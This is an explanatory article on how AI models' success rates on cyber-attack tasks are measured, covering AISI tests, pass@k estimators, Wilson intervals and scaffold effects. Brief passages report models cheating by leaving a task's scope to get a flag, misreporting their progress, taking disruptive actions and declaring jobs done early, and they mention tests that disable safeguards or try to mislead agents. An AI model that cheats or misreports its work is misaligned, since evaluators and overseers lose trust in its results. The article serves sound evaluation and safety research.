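# Measuring and Auditing the Success Rates of Language Models on Security Tasks

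## Security tasks, success rates and who uses them

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and code and uses them to answer or continue the text a user gives it. With access to a command line, it can also write a command, read the output and choose the next command. Developers call a model that works this way an agent. Much of computer security consists of reading code, logs and reports, and both attackers and defenders have found uses for agents. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that recognise attack patterns and adjust a network's defences in real time, and others that automate a whole attack chain.

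To measure a model's success rate on a security task, testers set it the task several times and divide the number of successes by the number of tries. Governments use success rates to judge what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a new model. Companies that build models publish the rates at release, and security teams use them to decide which jobs to automate. Many of the public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests leading models, often before release. Pass rates are the main statistics AISI reports from its pre-release tests, according to an October 2025 article from inside the institute, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

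Success rates have risen fast. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that in late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

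### The kinds of task

Some security tasks require only a written answer. A knowledge question might ask which port number encrypted web connections normally use (443). In threat-intelligence labelling, the model reads a prose account of a real intrusion and assigns the standard labels that analysts use to compare cases across organisations. For a paragraph about staff who received emails with an infected attachment, the correct label is "phishing". In alert triage, the model decides whether to close a warning from monitoring software or pass it to a person. For example, it might read a warning about a log-in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning, together with the employee's travel record.

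Other tasks concern vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner never intended. To test whether a model can find one, testers might give it the code of a small file-sharing site and see whether it finds that one page displays private files without checking that the visitor has logged in. To test whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability, testers give it a description of the flaw, and it has to demonstrate that the flaw is real. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, works this way. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it records how far the model gets with each, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment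 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Patching tasks require the model to fix the flaw. For the file-sharing site, the model would have to add the missing log-in check without locking out the members who are entitled to the files, so a test of the patch should cover both.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to recover a hidden string, the flag, from a live test system. The system might be a small website with a deliberate weakness, and the flag might be in a file that only the administrator should be able to open. Such a task tests one skill, or a few, in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack or defend by combining many steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers can report how many steps a model completed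 as well as whether it finished the attack.

The same success rate means different things across these tasks. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and almost 0% on a capture-the-flag task. If 99 alerts in 100 are harmless, a program that closes every alert is right 99% of the time but misses every real threat.

### One attempt, from prompt to score

For each attempt at the website task above, testers start a fresh copy of the website, and the model begins with no memory of earlier tries. It receives a prompt, which is a set of written instructions giving the goal, the address of the test machine and the rules. The rules matter because the model's task is to break into something. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) explains that each task has a defined scope, and that a model is cheating if it goes outside that scope to reach the flag.

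A model by itself only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to act on what it writes. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a test computer and feeds the output back. The scaffold also keeps track of the work so far. The model might look at a website's pages, try an idea, get an error message, and change its plan. This loop can repeat hundreds of times.

Testers set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. In its 2026 tests, AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens for some capture-the-flag attempts and 50 million for others. Testers may also cap the number of turns, the time or the money an attempt can use. AISI says that without a limit, tests become expensive and hard to compare.

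When the model submits a string that looks like the flag, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare the string with the stored flag and award 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Tasks with open-ended answers may need another model or a person as grader. A model scores 0 if it runs out of budget one command short of the flag, if it refuses to start, or if its test machine was broken and nobody noticed.

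The score therefore omits most of what happened, which can be found in the transcript, the full record of the model's messages and actions. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, to make sure cheating has not inflated the figures. Transcripts also show differences between models with similar pass rates. One may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress, as the institute noted in its 2025 article on transcripts.

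### Per-task rates and suite averages

The per-task success rate is the share of a model's attempts at one task that succeed under a stated set-up. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the rate is *c*/*n*, so three successes in five attempts give 60%. This rate estimates the chance that the next attempt at the same task, in the same set-up, will succeed.

Most headline figures are averages of such rates over a suite of tasks. An average of 50% over ten tasks could come from a model that always solves five of them and never solves the others, or from one that solves each of the ten half the time. Anyone who cares about a particular task needs to know which kind of model they have, and they can't learn that from the average.

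An average also depends on the mix of tasks, as the suite behind AISI's best-known figures illustrates. AISI calls these its narrow tasks, since each tests a specific skill such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In spring 2026 there were 95 of them in four difficulty tiers, and by July there were 96. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) defines the tiers by the human experience a task would typically call for:

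| Tier | Typical human experience | Tasks in AISI's 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI uses the 70-task subset for comparisons with older models. A model that solved everything in the lower three tiers and failed every expert task would still average 89% on this subset, which is a good reason to report the tiers separately.

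Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports spring 2026 expert-tier scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. These scores match 75, 72, 55 and 51 out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successful attempts. Mythos Preview's 68.6% is also a few points below the 73% that AISI had published for it in April.

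These scores are now out of date. By May 2026, AISI found that without a tight token budget, the newest models succeeded so often on the narrow tasks that it could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two later OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

### A rate belongs to a configuration

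"GPT-5.5 scores 71.4%" is shorthand for the score of GPT-5.5 with a particular prompt, scaffold and budget. The configuration is everything that testers hold fixed during a test: the model version, the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words), the budget and the safeguards. Safeguards are measures that developers add to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Changing any part of the configuration may change the success rate, even when the reported model name is the same.

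AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt but did not solve the sixth every time. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. The model was the same, so its lower success rate with the cap was partly due to the cap.

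The scaffold also affects the success rate. In work published in December 2025, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of security tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Different versions of a model can also share a name. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version under the same name finished it in six of ten the following month. With only ten attempts each, luck may explain part of the gap, but AISI thinks the newer version was stronger.

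A published rate that leaves out the configuration is therefore hard to use. AISI made this complaint about agent tests in general in 2026, saying that most of them reduce capability to one number and leave out how much compute the agent was allowed to use.

### The risk question and the reliance question

People use success rates to answer two different questions. A government assessing risk wants to know how often the model could succeed at its best (the risk question). To answer it, testers have to remove whatever might hold the model back, because a low score from a poor set-up would be falsely reassuring. Elicitation is the effort they put into prompts, tools and budget to bring out the model's best performance. They may also switch safeguards off. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals and measure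 the most the models could do, although the public versions have those safeguards on.

A defender deciding whether to rely on a model's output needs to know how often such output is right on their own software and network. The success rate should be measured with the version of the model they can get and a budget they are willing to spend.

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, a rate high enough to pose a serious risk but too low for a security team to rely on. An attacker can run the model again after a failure and needs only one success. AISI concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. Suppose a company's security team runs the same model once to check whether an intruder could get from an ordinary office computer to the main servers, and it finds no complete route. Even if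 its success rate on The Last Ones carried over to the company's network, which is a generous assumption, the model would fail to complete an existing route seven times in ten, so the clean result is very weak evidence that no route exists.

A higher success rate would help the team less than one might expect. AISI built The Last Ones with a route through it and can tell when a model has reached the end, but nobody has an answer key for the company's network. Flag tasks are also easy to check, because a wrong flag doesn't match. When a model reports a vulnerability in real software, somebody has to find out whether it exists, so precision, the share of reported findings that are real, matters most to that person. Safeguards widen the gap between test results and practical use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results come from models with their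 cyber safeguards disabled and do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. A defender who buys ordinary access may therefore be refused help that the testers received.

Some published rates fit neither question well. AISI caps many of its narrow-task attempts at 2.5 million tokens to compare models across several years, and it accepts that this understates what recent models can do. The resulting rates are good evidence of a trend, but they are too low for the risk question, and the test conditions are too unlike a real workplace for the reliance question. The British government has begun to look elsewhere for evidence on reliance. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world, and describes work on using frontier models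 in the government's own cyber defence.

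## Repeated attempts and statistical uncertainty

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026, although the testers changed nothing between attempts. A single attempt would have given a success rate of either 0% or 100%. The reliability of a success rate depends on how many attempts and how many tasks it is based on.

### Why identical attempts end differently

A language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

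*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on 500 programming tasks, running the full set ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The share of tasks solved varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. The remaining randomness comes partly from the hardware. Computers round off long decimals, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the processor and with how many requests the server is handling at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can determine which one the model produces.

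A small early difference in an agent's output can change whether it succeeds. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, a model's outputs matched for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. In one attempt, the agent went on to search a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and made the repair correctly. Each command's output becomes part of what the model reads next, so Bjarnason and colleagues expect early differences to have larger effects in longer tasks. They studied programming, but an agent on a capture-the-flag task works through the same loop, and tool timeouts and late server responses in the test system add further randomness.

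Some testers still assume that a low temperature guarantees repeatable outputs. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026), a test by the security firm TrustedSec, describes outputs at temperature 0.3 as deterministic. That seems inconsistent with its results, in which one model passed one challenge in 57 of 100 attempts.

### pass@k and pass^k

When attempts at the same task can have different outcomes, the chance of success depends on how many attempts a user gets and how many must succeed. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with a true success rate of *p* and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*.

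Testers don't know *p*. They know that *c* of their *n* attempts succeeded, and if they put *c*/*n* into those formulas in place of *p*, the answers for any *k* above 1 come out too low on average for pass@k and too high for pass^k. The standard estimators avoid this by counting combinations. Write the *n* results on cards and draw *k* of them without putting any back. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible hands, where C(*n*, *k*) means the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Of these, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain nothing but failures and C(*c*, *k*) nothing but successes, so:

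pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ten results form 45 pairs, of which 21 consist of two failures and 3 of two successes. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 53%, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. (Putting 30% into the simple formulas would have given 51% and 9%.) These estimators are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the testers repeated the whole test many times. A single estimate from ten attempts can still be far from the true value. The estimators require *n* to be at least *k*.

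Testers calculate the figure for each task and then average it over all the tasks in a suite. The result differs sharply between a suite in which the model has a success rate of 0.5 on every task and one in which it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Suite | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five attempts and the same chance of succeeding on all five. In the suite where the model solves each task either every time or never, further attempts don't change the measured success rate.

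Real suites fall between the case where every task has the same success rate and the case where the model solves each task either always or never. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 tasks had shared the same rate of 34.4%, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 below 1%.

Pass@k is the relevant metric for an attacker who can retry, provided that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and that failures have few consequences. Both conditions hold in a capture-the-flag task. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lower the chances of the next one, and every retry uses tokens.

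A defender who needs every output to be right should look at pass^k, which falls quickly as *k* grows. A model with a 95% success rate on a nightly check of one server has only a 36% chance of getting 20 nights in a row right. The same arithmetic applies when the defender's own AI agent is the target. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) tests whether agents keep to their security rules while something in their environment tries to mislead them, and uses pass^k for the chance that an agent holds out every time. The attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 1 − pass^k. If an agent holds out in 90% of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

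Pass^k describes repeated attempts at the *same* task, so it doesn't apply to defenders who give the model a different alert each time. In that case, the chance that the model handles all *k* alerts is its average success rate raised to the power *k*. On the all-or-nothing suite, pass^5 is 50%, but the model has only a 3% chance of solving all five tasks if they are picked at random.

### Confidence intervals

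A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus a margin. With few attempts, it can include impossible rates, such as −9% to 29% for one success in ten. Many testers therefore use the Wilson interval, which checks each possible true rate *p* against the observed rate. The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is the typical size of a chance deviation over *n* attempts when the true rate is *p*. The 95% interval includes every *p* that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate.

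Take three successes in ten. If the true rate were 60%, the standard error would be 15.5 points, and the observed 30% would lie just inside 1.96 of those. So 60% is in the interval, though only barely. Solving for both ends gives

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *r* is the observed rate *c*/*n* and *z* is 1.96. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

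| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 61 in 100 | 61% | 51% to 70% |

Security tests often give a model ten attempts at a task, which leaves its true success rate very uncertain. In *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises for training, gave ten models ten fresh attempts at each of ten challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one of the hard challenges in one of its ten attempts. Its true success rate on that challenge could be anything from 2% to 40%, while a model that failed all ten attempts could have a true rate as high as 28%, so the result is poor evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the better of the two.

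The same goes for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which succeeded in three and six of their ten attempts. If both had the same true success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

To avoid this problem, TrustedSec ran 100 attempts per task for each model, or 4,800 attempts across six models and eight challenges. McGrath points out that in ten runs, the difference between a 10% and a 30% pass rate is one pass against three. The Wilson intervals for those results overlap for most of their length, whereas the intervals for 10 and 30 successes in 100 do not overlap at all. The models' overall pass rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5%, but on one challenge they ranged from 37% to 100%, a gap too large to be due to luck with 100 attempts per model.

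The width of a confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the width takes about four times as many attempts.

### Few attempts and few tasks

TrustedSec's 100 attempts pin down a model's rate on each of the eight challenges, but they are little help in predicting its rate on a ninth. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty that comes from few attempts from the uncertainty that comes from few tasks. For a suite of *M* tasks with *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate (the square of its standard error) is

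(τ² + *v*/*N*) / *M*

Here τ² measures how much the true rates differ from task to task, and *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, which measures how much chance affects the result of a single attempt. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the *v* term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

Suppose the coin-flip and all-or-nothing suites have 20 tasks each. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 11 points for both, and the testers can't tell which kind of suite they have. With 100 attempts per task, the standard error falls to about 1 point on the coin-flip suite, where all the variation came from luck on individual attempts. On the all-or-nothing suite it stays at 11 points however many attempts they make, because a different set of 20 tasks might have contained more that the model can do.

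Those 11 points of uncertainty matter only to someone who wants to generalise beyond the tested tasks. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. On the all-or-nothing suite, one attempt per task is enough to determine benchmark accuracy, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain by 11 points. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government that wants to know what a model could do to networks outside the test needs to know its generalized accuracy.

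The percentages suggest that AISI's spring 2026 expert-tier scores rest on 21 tasks with five attempts at each. In that case, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model instead always or never solves each task, the margin for expert tasks in general is about 20 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, since both face the same hard ones, but GPT-5.5's lead of three successes in 105 attempts could easily be luck.

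The formula also treats the tasks as random draws from a wider population, but test designers choose tasks deliberately and often build several around one idea. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Hierarchical models

Testers can estimate both kinds of uncertainty together with a hierarchical model, whose levels match the structure of the data. At the bottom level, each attempt has a probability of success specific to its task. One level up, these probabilities come from a common distribution, and testers estimate its centre and spread from all the data. Further levels can group tasks by benchmark or skill, and extra terms can represent the effects of the language model, prompt or temperature.

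The levels allow the estimate for each task to draw on results from the other tasks. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, those attempts alone give an estimated success rate of 0%, which is probably too low. Suppose success rates on the other tasks in the suite cluster loosely around 50%, and this information counts about as much as two extra successes and two extra failures. The estimate then becomes 2 in 9, or 22%. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, it would be 2 in 104, or 2%, because the task's own results now outweigh the information from the other tasks. In a suite where the model either always or never succeeds at most tasks, success rates vary much more between tasks, so the other tasks carry less weight and five failures in five attempts would be enough to put the estimate close to zero.

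The AI Security Institute built a framework called HiBayES for this kind of analysis. The institute argues that conventional methods overfit evaluation data and don't track uncertainty across the levels, so they can overstate or understate what a model can do. NIST tried a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain averages but had narrower intervals.

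These gains depend on assumptions about how the tasks' success rates are distributed, and a wrong assumption could produce an interval that is narrow but misplaced. Analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. They can also use the fitted model to look for faults in the test. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the model to estimate each task's difficulty. A task that turns out far harder for every model than its designers intended may be broken.

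### The international joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of these methods by government bodies from nine members of an international network, including Singapore, Japan, the European Commission and the United Kingdom. UK AISI led the cybersecurity part. The aim was to learn how to test agents, so the report anonymises the two openly released models as Model E and Model F. Each model made ten attempts at every security task in Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The testers then varied the temperature, token budget, prompt and tools one at a time, and analysed the results with HiBayES.

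The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench. Most of the other changes had no clear effect, except that higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate. (The closing summary of findings attributes this to Model F, apparently by mistake.)

On many tasks, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. On Intercode, this happened with Model E on 39 of the 79 tasks (49%) and with Model F on 45 (57%). A single attempt at each of those tasks would not have shown this variation. The report suggests that future exercises consider pass@k.

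The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts per task, but going from five attempts to ten did not reduce it significantly. Milletarì and Kundu's formula gives a reason to expect this. Going from one attempt to five removes 80% of the variance due to luck, and the next five attempts remove only another 10% of the original amount. Additional attempts do not change the variance due to the choice of tasks.

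This finding doesn't conflict with TrustedSec's choice of 100 attempts, because the two tests had different purposes. Five attempts at each of 79 tasks give 395 results from which to calculate an average. But five attempts are far too few to estimate the rate on one particular task, since even five successes in five leave a Wilson interval of 57% to 100%. Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals stayed wide with ten attempts, especially when they split the results by temperature, tools or prompt.

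Repeating a test also doesn't correct a fault in it. Both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts, and the testers traced the failures to a probable fault in the test machine, which could not fetch a file that an ordinary browser could open. If so, the 20 failures don't show that the task is beyond these models, even though they give an interval of 0% to 16% for the success rate. In another task, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, and the testers blamed that mistake for four failures in ten attempts.

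### Erdem's 400 attempts on one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the largest study of how much attempts vary on a single security target. Earlier studies of attacking agents typically ran each model between one and ten times. Erdem ran four models 100 times each, in March 2026, against a purpose-built machine with three deliberately weak services. The prompt and scaffold stayed the same, and each attempt had at most 25 turns. All four models were well behind the frontier by then, so the study's findings on variation are more useful than its success rates.

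Full success meant breaking into all three services.

| Model | Full success | Two services | One | None | 95% interval for full success | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 77% to 91% | Quit almost at once (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 51% to 70% | Outage at the provider (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 | 46% to 65% | Ran out of turns (23 runs) |
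| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 | 18% to 34% | Declared the job done too early (52 runs) |

The models fell short for different reasons. A larger turn limit might have helped GPT-4o-mini, but it would have done little for qwen2.5-coder, which usually stopped on its own after one or two services. The sequence of attack stages also varied between runs. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences in its 100 runs, and Gemini followed 48.

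Claude's row in the table needs a correction. Erdem went back through the logs and found that Anthropic's servers had been overloaded. Of the 1,135 requests to Claude, 91 returned an "overloaded" error, and the scaffold recorded all of them as refusals. The errors arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real answers took two to five seconds. The scaffold did not retry after this type of error, and from the third turn onwards it ended the run. An early draft therefore reported that Claude had refused the task in 42% of runs, and interpreted these refusals as a safety behaviour that came and went at random. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure and found no genuine refusals in Claude's logs.

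The correction also affects the success rate. Outages interrupted 42 of Claude's runs, of which three recovered and succeeded. The other 58 runs all succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of 94% to 100%. On those runs Claude did better than Gemini, although it is 24 points behind in the table. Leaving out the interrupted runs may slightly overstate Claude's success rate, since a long run that was heading for failure was more likely to be interrupted. Erdem is inconsistent about whether the outages biased the 61% figure, denying it in one place but conceding in another that the figure is lower than the model itself would produce.

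The outages were also spread unevenly. Claude broke into the web service in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, as the overload got worse during the night. A Wilson interval assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so the table's interval of 51% to 70% doesn't describe either half of the night well.

The logs and code also show a second flaw. Erdem meant to run all four models at a temperature of 0.3, but the requests to Claude omitted the setting, so Anthropic's default of 1.0 applied. Claude's runs followed only 28 different sequences of stages. Erdem does not compare that number with the other models' because a higher temperature tends to add variety and the cut-off runs were nearly identical to one another. The scaffold also kept the full history for qwen2.5-coder but only about the last five exchanges for the other three models, so it is hard to tell how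 much of any difference between them comes from the models. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target, and plans to repeat the Claude runs with automatic retries after an overload.

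## How models, prompts and tools change the rate

The success rate on security tasks depends mainly on the model and its training, the wording of the prompt, the scaffold and tools, the reasoning effort, and safeguards that stop an attempt. To measure the effect of one of these factors, testers have to change it and hold the rest of the configuration fixed. Erdem did not fully manage this when comparing models.

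### Different models on the same tasks

AISI's Zero Energy range produced the sharpest difference between models so far. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not deliberately include a route through it. In results from December 2026, AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all the runs they completed.

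GPT-6 Astra's success rate depends on whether an interrupted run is counted. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 and had its twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. Excluding the interrupted run gives GPT-6 Astra a success rate of 100% (11 of 11), with a Wilson interval of 74% to 100%. Counting it as a failure gives 92% (11 of 12), with an interval of 65% to 99%.

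Leaving out a run that ended because of a fault in the test system is reasonable, because the fault is no evidence about the model. But doing so can inflate the success rate when faults are common, as it may have for Claude in Erdem's study. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median solve times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If faults had ended half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, quick successes would probably have been over-represented among the rest. Readers therefore need to know how many runs the testers started as well as how many finished.

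GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero in the configuration AISI used, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The two 100% scores should also be read with caution, because a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, and no security team was watching the network.

A single task can exaggerate the gap between two models if its difficulty falls between their abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier. The largest of these gaps, 49 points, is about half the 100-point gap on Zero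 Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for that model.

Models tested in the same scaffold can still run under different conditions. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) compared ten models in one scaffold on ten capture-the-flag challenges, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Average completion ranged from 5% for Nemotron-3 Nano to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Each model ran with its provider's default settings, and average token use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million per run. Some of the variation in completion may therefore come from how long the default settings let each model work.

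Comparisons between commercial models also can't show why one is better, since the models differ in size, data and training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers can train one model further and test it before and after in the same scaffold. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), for example, describes training open models on transcripts of attempts that had captured a flag. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@1 of 31.9% across three benchmarks.

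### The NYU CTF Bench study

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (April 2026) varied the model, the tools and the prompt on one set of tasks. The researchers ran 10 models from 7 providers on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, which come from university-level competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The models worked in D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan.

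The study had a factorial design, meaning the researchers tested combinations of settings. Two operating systems, with tips either on or off, give four combinations. Comparing all four shows whether tips help on one system and hurt on the other, which testers would miss if they changed only one setting at a time from a fixed starting point.

The researchers compared Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system, with an environment based on Kali Linux that had more than 100 security tools already installed. The Kali environment raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 of the 200 challenges. This was larger than the gap between the top two models, Claude 4.5 Opus, which solved 59% of the challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 52%. A model on a bare system may be able to install the tools it lacks, but it first has to identify them, and installing them uses part of its budget.

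Automatic prompting and category tips, which add help to the prompt, were less useful, and both often lowered the success rate in well-equipped environments. In automatic prompting, one agent examines the challenge and writes instructions for the agents that will attempt it. Category tips are general advice for a type of challenge, such as cryptography. The advice may have distracted models from better ideas of their own, but we can't confirm that from the success rates alone.

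The researchers also tried using different models for planning and execution. This brought no meaningful benefit, and using the same model for both consistently beat pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. They caution that their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold's tools and its provider's interface, so some of the difference between models comes from this fit, even when the scaffold is the same.

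The international joint testing exercise found no clear effect from changing its prompts either. To isolate the effect of wording, testers can write several versions of the same instructions and make repeated attempts with each. If success rates differ no more between versions than between batches of attempts with a single version, the wording has no detectable effect. Wording can still matter in other ways, for example by leading a model to give a correct answer in a form the grader can't read, or by making it less likely to cheat.

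### Scaffolds and tools

The environment in the NYU study added 9.5 points, but a change of scaffold can have a much larger effect. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make the program reach a particular point in its code. This is one of the skills used to find vulnerabilities. Each configuration got one attempt at each of the 60 tasks. In the runs below, the agents also had a feedback tool that reported how close an input came to the target.

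| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | |

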